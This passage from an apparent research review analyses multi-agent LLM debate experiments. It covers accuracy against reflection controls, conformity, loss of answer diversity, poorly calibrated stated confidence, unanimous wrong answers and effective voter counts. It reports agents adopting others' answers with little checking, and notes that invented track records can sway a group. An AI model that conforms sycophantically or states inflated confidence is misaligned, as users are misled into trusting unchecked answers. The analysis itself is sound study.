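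Qwen's six-point gap between reflection and debate on MMLU-Hard is also less reliable than it looks. Debate scored 63%, 65% and 54% in the three runs, and reflection scored 68%, 64% and 68%, so debate's one low run accounts for much of the difference. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7, debate scored slightly higher than reflection, 61.7% against 60.0%.

### More agreement and a weaker vote

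The messages made most groups agree more. After the last round on GSM-Hard, consensus strength in Qwen's groups was 83.5% with debate and 73.0% with reflection. In Llama's groups, it was 67.6% with debate and 46.5% with reflection. Consensus was also stronger with debate for both models on MMLU-Hard. Ministral's groups were the exception, with consensus strength of about 84% in both conditions on MMLU-Hard and a lower figure with debate (42.3%) than with reflection (55.2%) on GSM-Hard.

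Many of the changes behind this agreement were improvements. In the last round of debate on GSM-Hard, Qwen's agents abandoned 6.9% of their right answers and corrected 18.8% of their wrong ones. The corresponding rates were 10.9% and 8.0% for Llama's agents, and 70.0% and 10.7% for Ministral's. These rates must also be compared with a control, because agents abandon right answers when they revise alone too. In reflection, where they revised alone, Qwen's agents abandoned 6.2% of their right answers on GSM-Hard, so the other agents' messages can explain very little of the 6.9%.

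Qwen's group did worse even though the messages hardly made its agents less reliable. The average accuracy of the individual agents, which Bertalanič and Fortuna report separately, suggests that the vote was the reason. The last two columns below show the difference between the vote's accuracy and the average agent's.

| Test and model | Average agent, debate | Average agent, reflection | Added by the vote, debate | Added by the vote, reflection |
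|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 56.1% | 54.0% | 2.7 points | 7.0 points |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 14.4% | 37.3% | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 36.9% | 32.2% | 2.4 | 8.8 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 59.9% | 62.2% | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 59.0% | 63.5% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 43.8% | 42.4% | 1.2 | 5.3 |

In three of the six rows, the average agent was more accurate after debate than after reflection, but the vote was less accurate because voting added so little once the agents had become alike. The simple voting model predicts this loss of accuracy from copying, and a matched control confirms that the messages cause it.

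The same calculation explains why unrelated reasoning beat debate by 4.4 points for Qwen on GSM-Hard in the first table. The average agent given unrelated reasoning was right 55.1% of the time, slightly less often than in debate, so the whole advantage came from the vote, which added 8.1 points to answers that had stayed more varied. This counts against the explanation that Bertalanič and Fortuna suspect, which is that agents picked up useful arithmetic routines from the unrelated problems.

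Lost diversity may not explain all the harm from the messages, however. In another experiment, each Qwen agent read only two of the nine messages, picked at random. On MMLU-Hard, consensus strength ended at 81.6%, about the same as in reflection, but the vote still scored only 60.7%. With only 100 questions, the low score may be chance. If it isn't, the messages did some harm there that the level of agreement doesn't reflect.

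Bertalanič and Fortuna blame conformity. They report that up to 85.5% of debating agents gave the most frequent answer of the previous round. This figure includes agents that would have given the same answer anyway, and there is no equivalent figure for reflection. In Qwen's reflecting groups on MMLU-Hard, an average of 81.7% of agents already shared the most frequent answer without reading each other's messages. The increase in consensus strength relative to reflection is therefore a better measure of the messages' effect.

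### Right answers that no agent still holds

On GSM-Hard, oracle accuracy, which counts a right answer from any agent, developed as follows:

| Model and condition | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, debate | 39.7% | 66.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen, reflection | 39.7% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| Ministral, debate | 57.0% | 59.3% | 53.0% |
| Ministral, reflection | 57.0% | 66.0% | 67.0% |
| Llama, debate | 45.3% | 48.3% | 48.7% |
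| Llama, reflection | 45.3% | 53.7% | 54.7% |

Debate did not simply use up a stock of right answers from round 0. For Qwen and Llama, oracle accuracy was higher at the end of the debate than at the start. It rose further in reflection, so the messages mainly prevented agents from finding new right answers. Only Ministral's debating groups ended below their starting point. (The size of Qwen's gap is uncertain. Another table in the same paper puts its final oracle accuracy in reflection at 65.7%, which would reduce the gap from 5.8 points to 1.2.)

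The gaps are wider on MMLU-Hard, where Llama ended with an oracle accuracy of 69.3% after debate and 89.3% after reflection. But scattered answers can inflate oracle accuracy on a test with four options. Ten agents guessing at random would include the right letter 94.4% of the time ($1-0.75^{10}$), so a high score can mean that the agents know different things or only that their answers vary. Oracle accuracy is more informative on GSM-Hard, where the answer can be any whole number and a lucky guess is very unlikely.

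### Output limits and short messages

As in Choi's experiments, responses cut off by a length limit could have produced these results without any influence between agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna found many such responses in a first version of the MMLU-Hard experiment, which allowed 350 tokens per response. By round 2, 82.2% of Ministral's responses in debate had no readable answer, compared with 30.3% in reflection. On average, fewer than two of the ten agents in debate still had a vote. Debate scored 40.7% and reflection 67.0%.

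They then raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, which gave the results in the tables above. Ministral's responses all became readable, and reflection's lead shrank from 26.3 points to 3.3. The lead also fell for Llama, from 4.0 points to 2.7, but grew for Qwen, from 3.7 to 6.0. So cut-off responses explain most of Ministral's original deficit but not the general pattern.

The limit stayed at 350 tokens for GSM-Hard. In every condition, at most 0.9% of responses had no readable answer. Dividing the total output by ten agents and three rounds gives an average of about 80 tokens per response for Qwen and Llama, and 113 for Ministral in debate, which also suggests that the limit seldom mattered. With averages this low, the program can rarely have needed to shorten Qwen's or Llama's reasoning to fit the 140 tokens allowed per message.

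The messages were short mostly because the prompt told agents to keep their reasoning short, with a maximum of four lines for the first answer. Four lines about multiplying large numbers give a reader little to check. In theory, debate helps when agents can recognise a good argument that they could not have produced, but these agents saw few full arguments. The experiment is therefore a fair test of debate in short messages between small models, but it is a poor test of debate in which agents explain themselves at length.

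### Three agents that start from the same answers

Li and colleagues reached the opposite result about accuracy. Their follow-up experiment saves the round 0 answers of three copies of a model and runs both conditions from them, so that debate and private revision can differ only in the three rounds that follow. In private revision, an agent gets the debate prompt with only its own previous response in it. (An earlier trial with separately drawn first answers had found no difference: on 162 comparable questions, each method was right three times when the other was wrong.)

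The experiments covered ten open models with up to about 14 billion parameters on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, and two of the ten on 2,000 questions from SuperGPQA, another difficult multiple-choice test. Private revision was 1.44 to 4.81 percentage points less accurate than debate in all twelve pairings of model and test.

These figures count every tie as a wrong answer, and private revision leaves many more groups tied than debate does. Yet a user who faced three different answers could pick one at random and, if one of them was right, would succeed a third of the time. Li and colleagues therefore also give a tied group that credit. Six of the twelve settings show how much this changes:

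| Private revision minus debate, in percentage points | Ties count as wrong | Ties credited |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, MMLU-Pro | −4.81 | −1.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MMLU-Pro | −4.45 | −1.62 |
| Gemma-3-4B, MMLU-Pro | −3.28 | +0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | −2.15 | −0.42 |
| Qwen3-14B, MMLU-Pro | −1.44 | −0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B, SuperGPQA | −3.89 | −1.00 |

Across the twelve settings, scores range from 1.62 points below debate's to 0.38 above. Debate's average lead is 3.0 points when ties count as wrong and 0.6 when they earn credit. Nearly four fifths of the lead therefore came from settling ties, which a random choice would have done just as well. The remaining lead is small but probably real, since the 95% interval still excludes zero in seven settings.

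Debate also made agents more likely to follow each other, toward both right and wrong answers. In every setting, it produced more helpful switches than private revision, but also more switches from a right majority to a wrong one. Private revision more often turned a right majority into a tie. For Gemma-3-4B, private revision caused 2.8 fewer switches from right to wrong per hundred questions than debate, but 2.5 more from right to tied, so the total losses were nearly equal.

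A debate prompt without messages from other agents might confuse a model, which would make the control unfair. To check this, Li and colleagues instead gave two models, Qwen3-8B and Granite-4.1-8B, a neutral request for self-review. Private revision still scored about 2.5 points lower than debate, with ties counted as wrong.

### Reasoning models in the same experiment

The same control exists for the eleven combinations of reasoning model and test whose debates never lowered accuracy. Debate gave more right answers than private revision in all eleven, and the interval for the difference excludes zero in seven. The difference ranges from one question out of 1,324, for Qwen3-14B on the hardest MATH problems, to 50 out of 1,324, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting.

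Comparison with round 0 shows whether these leads came from debate raising accuracy or from private revision lowering it. On MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-20b at the low setting rose from 69.2% to 73.3% in debate and to about 72% in private revision, so about two thirds of its gain did not require messages from other agents. On MATH, the same model gained 5.4 points in debate but only about 1.6 in private revision. R1-Distill-Llama-8B had the same MMLU-Pro accuracy before and after debate, 47.2%. Its debating groups got 44 more questions right out of 1,000 than its private ones only because private revision lowered accuracy.

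Li and colleagues count ties as wrong in all eleven comparisons and do not report scores that give ties credit. Some of these leads may therefore also come from resolving ties, particularly on MATH, where gpt-oss-20b started with 108 tied questions.

### How early an agent changes its mind

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, studied what happens inside an agent when it reads a message, which accuracy after the last round cannot show. They interrupted agents, edited the messages they read and blocked parts of the models' internal processing. Their test has 2,400 questions, 800 each on knowledge and reasoning, on values, and on safety. Of these, 700 questions, such as whether legislators should face strict term limits, have no reference answer, but a change of answer still shows influence.

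Batra and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In each group, three copies of one model revised their answers for three rounds, either in debate or in a matched reflection condition. The researchers limited responses to 2,048 tokens because Qwen3.5-9B ran out of space in 28% to 50% of its responses under the 512-token limit that Choi and colleagues used.

The first experiment uses responses in which an agent changed its answer. The program keeps the prompt the agent read, removes the agent's reply, and adds the opening of the final answer line, so the model must choose an option before writing any reasoning. If its most likely choice is the answer the agent gave in its original reply, the change was already determined when the agent finished reading.

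When an agent changes its answer after reading the others, the reasoning it writes often supports an answer it would have given without that reasoning. On Qwen3.5-9B, this was true of 65.4% of the changed answers in debate and 22.3% in reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. The share also depends on the topic. For Qwen, it was 75% to 78% on moral dilemmas and questions of ethics, and 100% on a small set of factual questions, which may require little reasoning.

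Part of the gap between debate and reflection has a simpler explanation. In debate, the prompt often already contains the agent's new answer. In reflection, the only earlier answer in the prompt is the one the agent is about to give up. A model that must answer immediately will tend to repeat that answer, which cannot match the new one.

One of the control experiments fits this explanation. Batra and colleagues inserted reasoning about a different question before the forced answer, and the gap between debate and reflection on Qwen fell from 43 points to 4.6. This was mainly because the rate in reflection rose from 22.3% to 48.0%, while the rate in debate fell only from 65.4% to 52.6%. The unrelated reasoning apparently made the reflecting agents less likely to keep their old answers. Neutral filler of the same length had almost no such effect and left a gap of 47 points, so the extra length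 was not the cause.

The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of how much the other agents hurry a decision. The share of Qwen's changes that the forced answer predicted, 65.4%, is more informative. The forced answer failed to predict about a third of Qwen's changes and half of Gemma's, and reasoning still made a difference in those cases.

### Which part of a message has the effect

To measure the influence of a message, Batra and colleagues compare the probabilities that the model assigns to two options just before it answers. If $X$ is the agent's previous answer and $Y$ is the answer of an agent that disagrees with it, the adoption margin is

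$$m=\log p(Y)-\log p(X)$$

An increase of 1 in the margin multiplies the odds of $Y$ against $X$ by about 2.7.

They then edited the messages. Keeping only the final answer lines raised Qwen's margin by 0.59 compared with a prompt without messages, which multiplies the odds of switching by 1.8. Keeping only the reasoning raised it by 1.31 (a factor of 3.7), and keeping the full messages raised it by 1.95 (a factor of 7). Reasoning therefore accounted for about 69% of the sum of the two separate effects. Its share was 60% on Gemma, and between 66% and 70% for all three models on questions about values.

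This is evidence against the urn model of debate, in which an agent only counts answers. It fits better with the latent concept model, in which the content of a response can outweigh the number of agents that agree with it. The 69% is probably somewhat too high, because the edit removes only the line with the final answer, and the conclusion is often clear from the argument before it.

Together, the two experiments suggest how an answer could spread through a group. An agent reads an answer with an argument and adopts it at once. It then writes its own argument for that answer, which the others read in the next round as further support. The two agents appear to have reached the same conclusion by reasoning, although the second did little independent checking. Batra and colleagues do not trace this process from one agent to the next, but there is evidence for each step.

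### The effect of a name

The way a prompt labels its messages also affects which response an agent favours. Batra and colleagues swapped an agent's own previous response with that of an agent that disagreed, keeping the wording of both, so that the other agent's text was labelled as the agent's own. This moved the margin towards that text by 0.75 on Qwen, 1.09 on Llama and 1.30 on Gemma, which multiplies the odds by 2.1, 3.0 and 3.7. Moving a response to another place in the prompt changed the margin by at most 0.03.

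Agents therefore favour a text because it appears to be theirs, regardless of its content. Liang and colleagues suspected that this sort of rigidity causes degeneration of thought, and this experiment isolates it far better than their count of disagreements did. In a debate, this rigidity works against diversity collapse because it makes each agent slower to give up its own answer.

Another experiment added a description of the agent that had written a message. It was either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The record had more influence than the status on all three models:

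| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong record instead of a poor one | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.91 |
| Professor instead of ordinary person | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Professor with a poor record instead of no description | −0.20 | −0.99 | −0.97 |

Trusting a good record over a title is sensible, but these records were invented and the agents could not check them. A designer who describes one agent as reliable can therefore pull the whole group towards its answers, even if the description is false. In an ordinary same-model group no agent has a title or a record, so these effects did not influence the results of Bertalanič and Fortuna or Li and colleagues.

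### Blocking the route from message to answer

Language models use an operation called attention to draw on earlier tokens when processing a later one. Batra and colleagues prevented all tokens after the disagreeing agents' messages from attending to those messages. They then measured how much of the messages' influence disappeared, counting the effect of replacing the messages with neutral filler as 100%.

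Blocking attention removed 132% of the influence on Llama, 117% on Gemma and 80% on Qwen3.5-9B. Values above 100% mean that the block changed the margin more than deleting the messages did, so the researchers treat them as all of the influence. Only 8 of the Qwen model's 32 layers use attention that can be blocked. The other 24 keep a running summary of the text, and some of the influence evidently passes through it.

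Blocking only the last step before the answer removed much less of the influence, about 20% to 30%. Most of the influence therefore reaches the answer indirectly, through the model's processing of the text between the messages and the answer. As a control, Batra and colleagues instead blocked an equally long part of the agent's own earlier response. The influence of the other agents then rose by 14% on Qwen and 20% on Gemma. An agent is easier to persuade when it can't access its own reasoning, which agrees with the experiment on labels.

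The blocking experiment has limited practical implications for debate as a method. It confirms that the answer changes because of the text of the messages, not because the prompt is longer. It also shows that researchers who look only at attention may miss part of the messages' influence in newer models.

### Why reflection wins in one experiment and debate in another

Bertalanič and Fortuna found that reflection beat debate by 1.7 to 6 points in most of their comparisons, while Li and colleagues found that it trailed debate by 1.4 to 4.8 points. Giving credit for ties reduces debate's advantage in Li and colleagues' results to about half a point, which still conflicts with the moderate loss from debate that Bertalanič and Fortuna found.

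The number of agents probably explains much of it, because copying reduces accuracy more in a larger group. If independent agents that are each right 60% of the time became copies of one another, the accuracy of their vote would fall by 4.8 points with three agents and by 13.3 points with ten, with ties settled by chance. Ten agents also have fewer ties for a debate to settle.

Model size is a weaker explanation, since both experiments include models of about eight billion parameters. When Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated their GSM-Hard test on 100 questions with the larger Qwen2.5-32B, reflection's lead grew from 2.2 points to 4.4. Consensus strength in debate reached 96.5%, and no group changed its majority answer between rounds 1 and 2.

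The kind of model may matter more. On MMLU-Hard, ten copies of the reasoning model Qwen3-8B scored 86% in round 0, 87% after reflection and 90% after debate. On GSM-Hard, they scored 73%, 73.6% and 72%. Each test had 100 questions, so these differences amount to a few answers, but the gain on MMLU-Hard suggests that a group of ten can benefit from one another's messages when its members reason at length.

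Batra and colleagues ran a third comparison, leaving out questions with unreadable answers and using three agents, as Li did. Debate and reflection were about equally accurate for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, although debate led to more unanimous errors. For Llama-3.1-8B, debate was clearly better, because reflection lowered the model's accuracy. The same Llama model did slightly better with reflection in Bertalanič and Fortuna's groups of ten, so which method is better does not depend on the model alone. The two experiments also differ in the number of agents, the questions, the length of the responses and the temperature, which was 0.4 in the groups of ten and 1.0 in the groups of three. At a higher temperature, an agent that revises alone is more likely to abandon a right answer, and the other agents' messages may help prevent this.

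Ministral's failure on GSM-Hard fits none of these explanations. Its agents lost 70% of their right answers in the last round of debate, but their consensus strength also fell, so they were not converging. Almost all of their responses were readable. Unrelated reasoning hurt them too, though less. Long prompts therefore seem to disturb this model, and relevant ones disturb it more, but nobody has shown why.

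It is also unclear whether the answers that agents adopt immediately are worse than those they reach while reasoning. The forced answers collected by Batra and colleagues could settle this for the 1,700 questions with a reference answer, but the published rates combine changes towards the right answer with changes away from it. Measuring the effect of group size would require a different experiment that compares three copies of one model with ten, starting from saved first answers and using the same questions, prompts and token limits.

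## Confidence and agreement measured against accuracy

To a user who sees only the final answers, an agent that has adopted another's answer looks like independent confirmation.

### Three meanings of confidence

Researchers use "confidence" for at least three things. One is the number an agent states with its answer, such as 90 out of 100. Another is a debater's estimate of its chance of winning, which depends on the judge as well as on the truth. People also call a group confident when most of its agents agree, which consensus strength measures. One can be high while another is low. For example, five agents that all answer A with a stated confidence of 55 agree completely but are individually unsure, and two debaters on opposite sides can each be sure of winning.

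An agent's stated confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Suppose agents P, Q and R each answer ten questions and get six right. P states 90% confidence every time, so it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Q states 60% every time, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a user find the four mistakes. R states 80% on five questions and gets four of them right, and states 40% on the other five and gets two right. R is as well calibrated as Q, and its stated confidence also helps a user decide which answers to check.

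*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tests debates between copies of one model. Answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more were right about 58% of the time, less often than answers with a stated confidence between 60% and 70%, which were right 62.9% of the time.

### Two debaters that both expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate six policy motions. Each debater had an assigned side and gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. The two sides wrote their openings without seeing each other's, so the openings correspond to round 0. After each of its speeches, a debater placed a bet from 0 to 100 on its own victory. Each of the four settings had 60 debates, and therefore 120 bets after each speech.

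| Setting | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Debates with both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Own copy, described as equally capable | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Own copy, with a stated chance of exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Own copy, with bets visible to both sides | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' bets on winning should add up to 100%. In debates between different models, the closing bets added up to about 167% on average.

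The rise in the average bet over the rounds is a separate mistake. A debater's current bet should already include any expected gain from later speeches, and if the speeches do favour one side, the other side's bet should fall by as much. The average should therefore stay the same. It rose even among debaters that had just been told they were facing a copy of themselves and had an even chance of winning. Most of that rise came after the opening speeches, and the last increase was not statistically significant.

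Both sides in a single debate could have good reason to be confident of winning, because they had different information. Each had read its own latest speech but not its opponent's. Prasad and Nguyen therefore go too far when they call it mathematically impossible for both sides to have a high chance of winning. But it cannot happen often. If more than three quarters of all bets above 75% are to win, both sides can place such a bet in less than a third of debates, even if every other debate has one such bet and it always wins. The share between different models was 61.7%, far above this limit.

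People show this kind of overconfidence too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did. The prompt also affects how confident the models are. When it asked them to consider why their opponent could win, their average bet rose by only about three points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. The models tested, which include o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are several generations old, and nobody has shown that current models bet in the same way.

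The experiment measures the debaters' confidence that they will win, not their confidence that a factual answer is correct. The motions had no answer key and the debaters did not choose their sides, so a bet of 83% is a forecast of a judge's decision and does not show whether the model would defend the motion if it could choose. Prasad and Nguyen also could not compare the bets with reliable verdicts, because their AI judges disagreed with each other and gave different verdicts on identical debates. The results are most relevant to designs like Liang's, in which two opposed debaters argue before a judge. They do not show that agents become surer of wrong answers when they are free to change them.

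### Stated confidence in an answer

Bertalanič and Fortuna's agents stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer, whether in debate, in private reflection, or after reading unrelated reasoning. The table shows the average confidence of agents that were right minus that of agents that were wrong after the last round. It also shows overconfidence, which is average stated confidence minus the average agent's accuracy.

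| Test and model | Gap, debate | Gap, reflection | Gap, unrelated reasoning | Overconfidence, debate | Overconfidence, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 2.4 points | 3.4 | 1.6 | 41.8 points | 43.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 1.9 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 7.4 | 9.3 | 7.4 | 52.4 | 56.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 35.2 | 31.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 39.9 | 34.7 |
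| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 40.9 | 43.4 |

The gap in stated confidence between right and wrong agents is smaller after debate than after reflection in all six rows, so after debate, confidence was a worse guide to which agents were right. (Two of Ministral's gaps on GSM-Hard, 5.9 and 2.7, can't be exact, because they would put the average confidence of its right agents above 100.) Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the smaller gap to sycophancy, meaning that agents become confident in whatever the others say. Their control makes this doubtful, because unrelated reasoning shrank the gap by about as much, so a long prompt full of other text may be enough to cause the effect.

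Debate did not consistently make the agents more overconfident. Overconfidence was higher than in reflection in three rows and lower in three, and average stated confidence differed by at most 1.6 points between the two conditions. Confidence had little room to rise, because between 78.5% and 95.6% of the scores were already 100 before any exchange (round 0). Even then, the scores carried little information about accuracy, as right agents were only 1.6 to 4.6 points more confident than wrong ones.

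Stated confidence does rise during discussion when it starts far enough below 100%. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), it rose by 10.5 points over discussions that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 points over those that ended with a right one. Confidence in the discussions that ended wrong still finished slightly lower, at nearly 90%, so it must have started further behind. Some of its larger rise may only reflect that it had more room below 100%. Even so, the gap in confidence, which could have warned users that an answer was wrong, shrank by about five points.

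A rise in confidence is not always a mistake. If two agents are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, an answer that both give is right with probability

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2+0.2^2}\approx 0.94$$

so both should become more confident when they find that they agree. If one of them copied the other, the probability stays at 0.8.

In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) had two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, answer 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model answered first, and the other read its answer and either agreed or criticised it. If they disagreed, the exchange continued for up to four turns in total. Models that gave in to criticism often became more confident in the new answer than they had been in the old one, and models that defended their answer did not become less confident.

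The models made poor use of criticism, but the exchange still corrected many mistakes. In 577 cases (5.7% of the questions), the first model was wrong with a stated confidence above 90% and the other model corrected it. A rule that accepted every confident first answer would have kept these mistakes. Overall accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3 and from 78.0% to 87.5% for DeepSeek-R1.

Vamosi and Forkert had no control in which each model revised its answers alone, so some of this gain may come from the extra turn. They also told the first model to be confident, which makes its high confidence scores less informative. Still, their result is a reason not to treat rising confidence as proof of failure. By the end, the models agreed on all but 148 questions, and about a tenth of the agreed answers were wrong.

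According to the belief model in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, sharing confidence would help if agents' stated confidence tracked correctness. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025), debates in which agents shared their confidence corrected more errors in most settings, although the raw scores often failed to show which agent was more knowledgeable. Rescaling the scores to match past accuracy raised final accuracy from 80.1% to 83.5% in one pairing on MMLU but did not help consistently.

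### Errors that no agent disputes

Since the numbers that agents state are so uninformative, a user might look at how many agents agree instead. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) compares the same panel's verdicts before and after debate:

| | Round 0 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| Wrong majorities | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong and unanimous | 8 | 22 |
| Wrong but split | 16 | 0 |

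Debate corrected two wrong verdicts and did not make any correct ones wrong. However, the vote was split on two thirds of the errors in round 0, and by round 3 it was unanimous on every remaining error. Most of the change happened in a single round.

The initial disagreement that debate removed was only a weak warning of error. Unanimity rose by 60 percentage points, so at least 60% of the verdicts must have been split at the start. A user who checked every split verdict would have checked at least 60% of all verdicts to find 67% of the errors, which is hardly better than checking at random. The size of the majority may have been a better guide than whether anyone dissented, but debate erased that information too.

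*From Debate to Decision* (2026) reports that of 1,963 questions on which the agents disagreed at first, 469 (23.9%) ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer by round 3. A system that stops as soon as everyone agrees would accept all 469 wrong answers. This count has no control, though, and agents that revise in private also sometimes end up agreeing on a wrong answer.

Batra and colleagues compared debate with a matched reflection condition. After three rounds, Qwen3.5-9B's groups were unanimous and wrong on 9.8% of questions in debate and 6.6% in reflection. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 19.2% and 11.8%, and the rate for Gemma-4-E4B was 3.6 percentage points higher in debate than in reflection. Debate thus produced 3.1 to 7.4 points more unanimous error than reflection, while it was 0.5 to 1.2 points more accurate than the round 0 vote.

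Qwen's groups were wrong on 10.8% of questions after debate and unanimously wrong on 9.8%, so about nine in ten of their errors had no dissenting vote. For Llama's groups, the share was between eight and nine in ten.

### Where the agreement comes from

Batra and colleagues also ran twelve rounds on 600 questions. Of the groups that disagreed in round 0, 94% to 99% were unanimous by round 12 in debate, compared with 35% to 37% in reflection, so extra turns alone left most disagreements unresolved. In 70% to 90% of the debating groups, depending on the model, no agent changed its answer after the first revision.

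Most of this agreement extends an existing majority. Among groups that began with a two-to-one split and were unanimous after three rounds of debate, the final answer matched the initial majority in 73% to 83% of cases. For Qwen and Gemma, the share was about the same whether the final answer was right or wrong. For Llama, it was 80% when the final answer was wrong and 64% when it was right.

When a third agent joins the other two, the group's answer looks more certain but does not change. When the first majority was wrong, Qwen's and Llama's debating groups both ended unanimous on that same wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama in reflection. A persuasive agent sometimes turns a correct majority into a unanimous error, but these figures show that groups more often reach agreement by keeping the first majority's answer.

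The wording of the prompt can also make a wrong consensus more likely. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* varies how the prompt describes the relations between three agents. Of the questions the agents initially disagreed on, 11.2% ended in a wrong consensus when all the relations were negative and 32.0% when all were positive. Groups that began with a correct majority reached a wrong consensus no more often with positive relations (1.9%) than with negative ones (2.8%), so the additional errors must have come from groups that began with a wrong majority or three different answers. Agents with positive relations seem to have stopped objecting to mistakes that the group was already likely to make.

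### How many voters remain

Batra and colleagues summarize the loss of independence as a number of effective voters. Their formula for $n$ agents, $n/(1+(n-1)r)$, has the same form as Liu and colleagues' formula for correlated votes, but $r$ is here the correlation between the agents' correctness. With three agents and a correlation of 0.9, the result is

$$\frac{3}{1+2\times 0.9}=\frac{3}{2.8}\approx 1.07$$

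so the three count as barely more than one. At this correlation, the ceiling that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives for a group of any size is 1.11 voters.

On questions that divided the agents in round 0, the estimates are:

| Model | Debate, 3 rounds | Reflection, 3 rounds | Debate, 12 rounds | Reflection, 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.18 | 2.34 | 1.02 | 2.10 |
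| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.15 | 1.80 | 1.07 | 1.70 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.33 | 2.25 | 1.02 | 1.77 |

The choice of questions makes the contrast between debate and reflection look larger than it would be in ordinary use. Across all questions with a reference answer, three debating agents counted as 1.07 voters after three rounds for each model, and three reflecting agents counted as only 1.27 to 1.62. Copies of one model tend to get the same questions wrong even if they never communicate, because the same questions are hard for every copy.

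Using different models does not guarantee independence either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the same formula to nine models from seven families that judged texts separately, and finds that they were equivalent to about two independent votes. This corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.44 before any debate. Unanimity in round 0 is therefore weaker evidence than the number of agents suggests, and debate weakens it further.

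An answer reached by debate can be more accurate than one agent's first guess even when the number of effective voters is low. If three independent agents vote and then all adopt the majority answer, their correlation becomes 1 and they count as one voter, but the answer keeps the accuracy of a three-way vote. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula for effective voters describes the effect of averaging errors, not the accuracy of a majority. The figure of 1.07 voters means that counting the agents again after the debate adds almost nothing to asking one of them.

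### What a user can infer from unanimity

Suppose the three independent agents from the earlier example, each right 60% of the time on two-option questions, hold a debate in which a lone dissenter always joins the majority.

| What the user sees | Share of questions | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree in round 0 | 28% | 77% |
| Two agree in round 0 | 72% | 60% |
| All three agree after debate | 100% | 65% |

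The majority is right on 64.8% of the questions both before and after the debate, and the debate doesn't turn any correct majority answer into a wrong one. But a user needs to see the first answers, not just the final ones, to tell the questions where the majority is right 77% of the time from those where it is right 60% of the time.

Real agents share misconceptions, so their unanimity in round 0 deserves less trust than the 77% suggests. But their debates lose about as much information as the one in the example. In Qwen's twelve-round runs, 99.3% of debating groups ended unanimous, including those that had agreed from the start, so unanimity hardly distinguished one question from another. In reflection, 83.6% of groups ended unanimous, and disagreement in the other 16.4% would have alerted a user.

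A unanimous answer after debate deserves about as much trust as the system's usual accuracy on similar questions warrants, regardless of the number of agents. Some extra trust is reasonable if the agents already agreed before reading each other's messages, but caution is warranted if they began divided. On questions where agents began divided, Batra and colleagues found that between 40% and 57% of debating groups had settled on a wrong answer by round 12. These rates are imprecise because each estimate is based on only about 45 groups, but they are far above the error rates for all questions.

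The main exception is a debate in which a lone agent persuades the others with a proof or calculation that a user can check. The final answer may then deserve more trust than the first vote did, because of the check rather than the other agents' agreement. To recognize such a case, a user needs the round 0 answers, which every debate already produces and the system only has to save.

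## Studies of idea generation and long conversations

Variety is part of the goal when someone asks for research ideas or story openings, because ten good proposals for the same experiment are only slightly more useful than one.

Studies of idea generation measure diversity mainly with embeddings, because two research proposals can describe the same study in different words. These studies also compare wording as a second check.

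### One session or many

Debates can produce diversity within a session, among the agents' texts, or across sessions, among the final outputs of separate debates. Either can occur without the other, and a user who repeats a request sees only diversity across sessions. Suppose five agents write story ideas in each of five sessions. If all the agents settle on a detective story in the first session, a sea voyage in the second, and so on, the user sees five different ideas even though the agents agreed in every session. If every session instead ends with the same five different stories and the judge always picks the detective story, the user sees the same idea each time.

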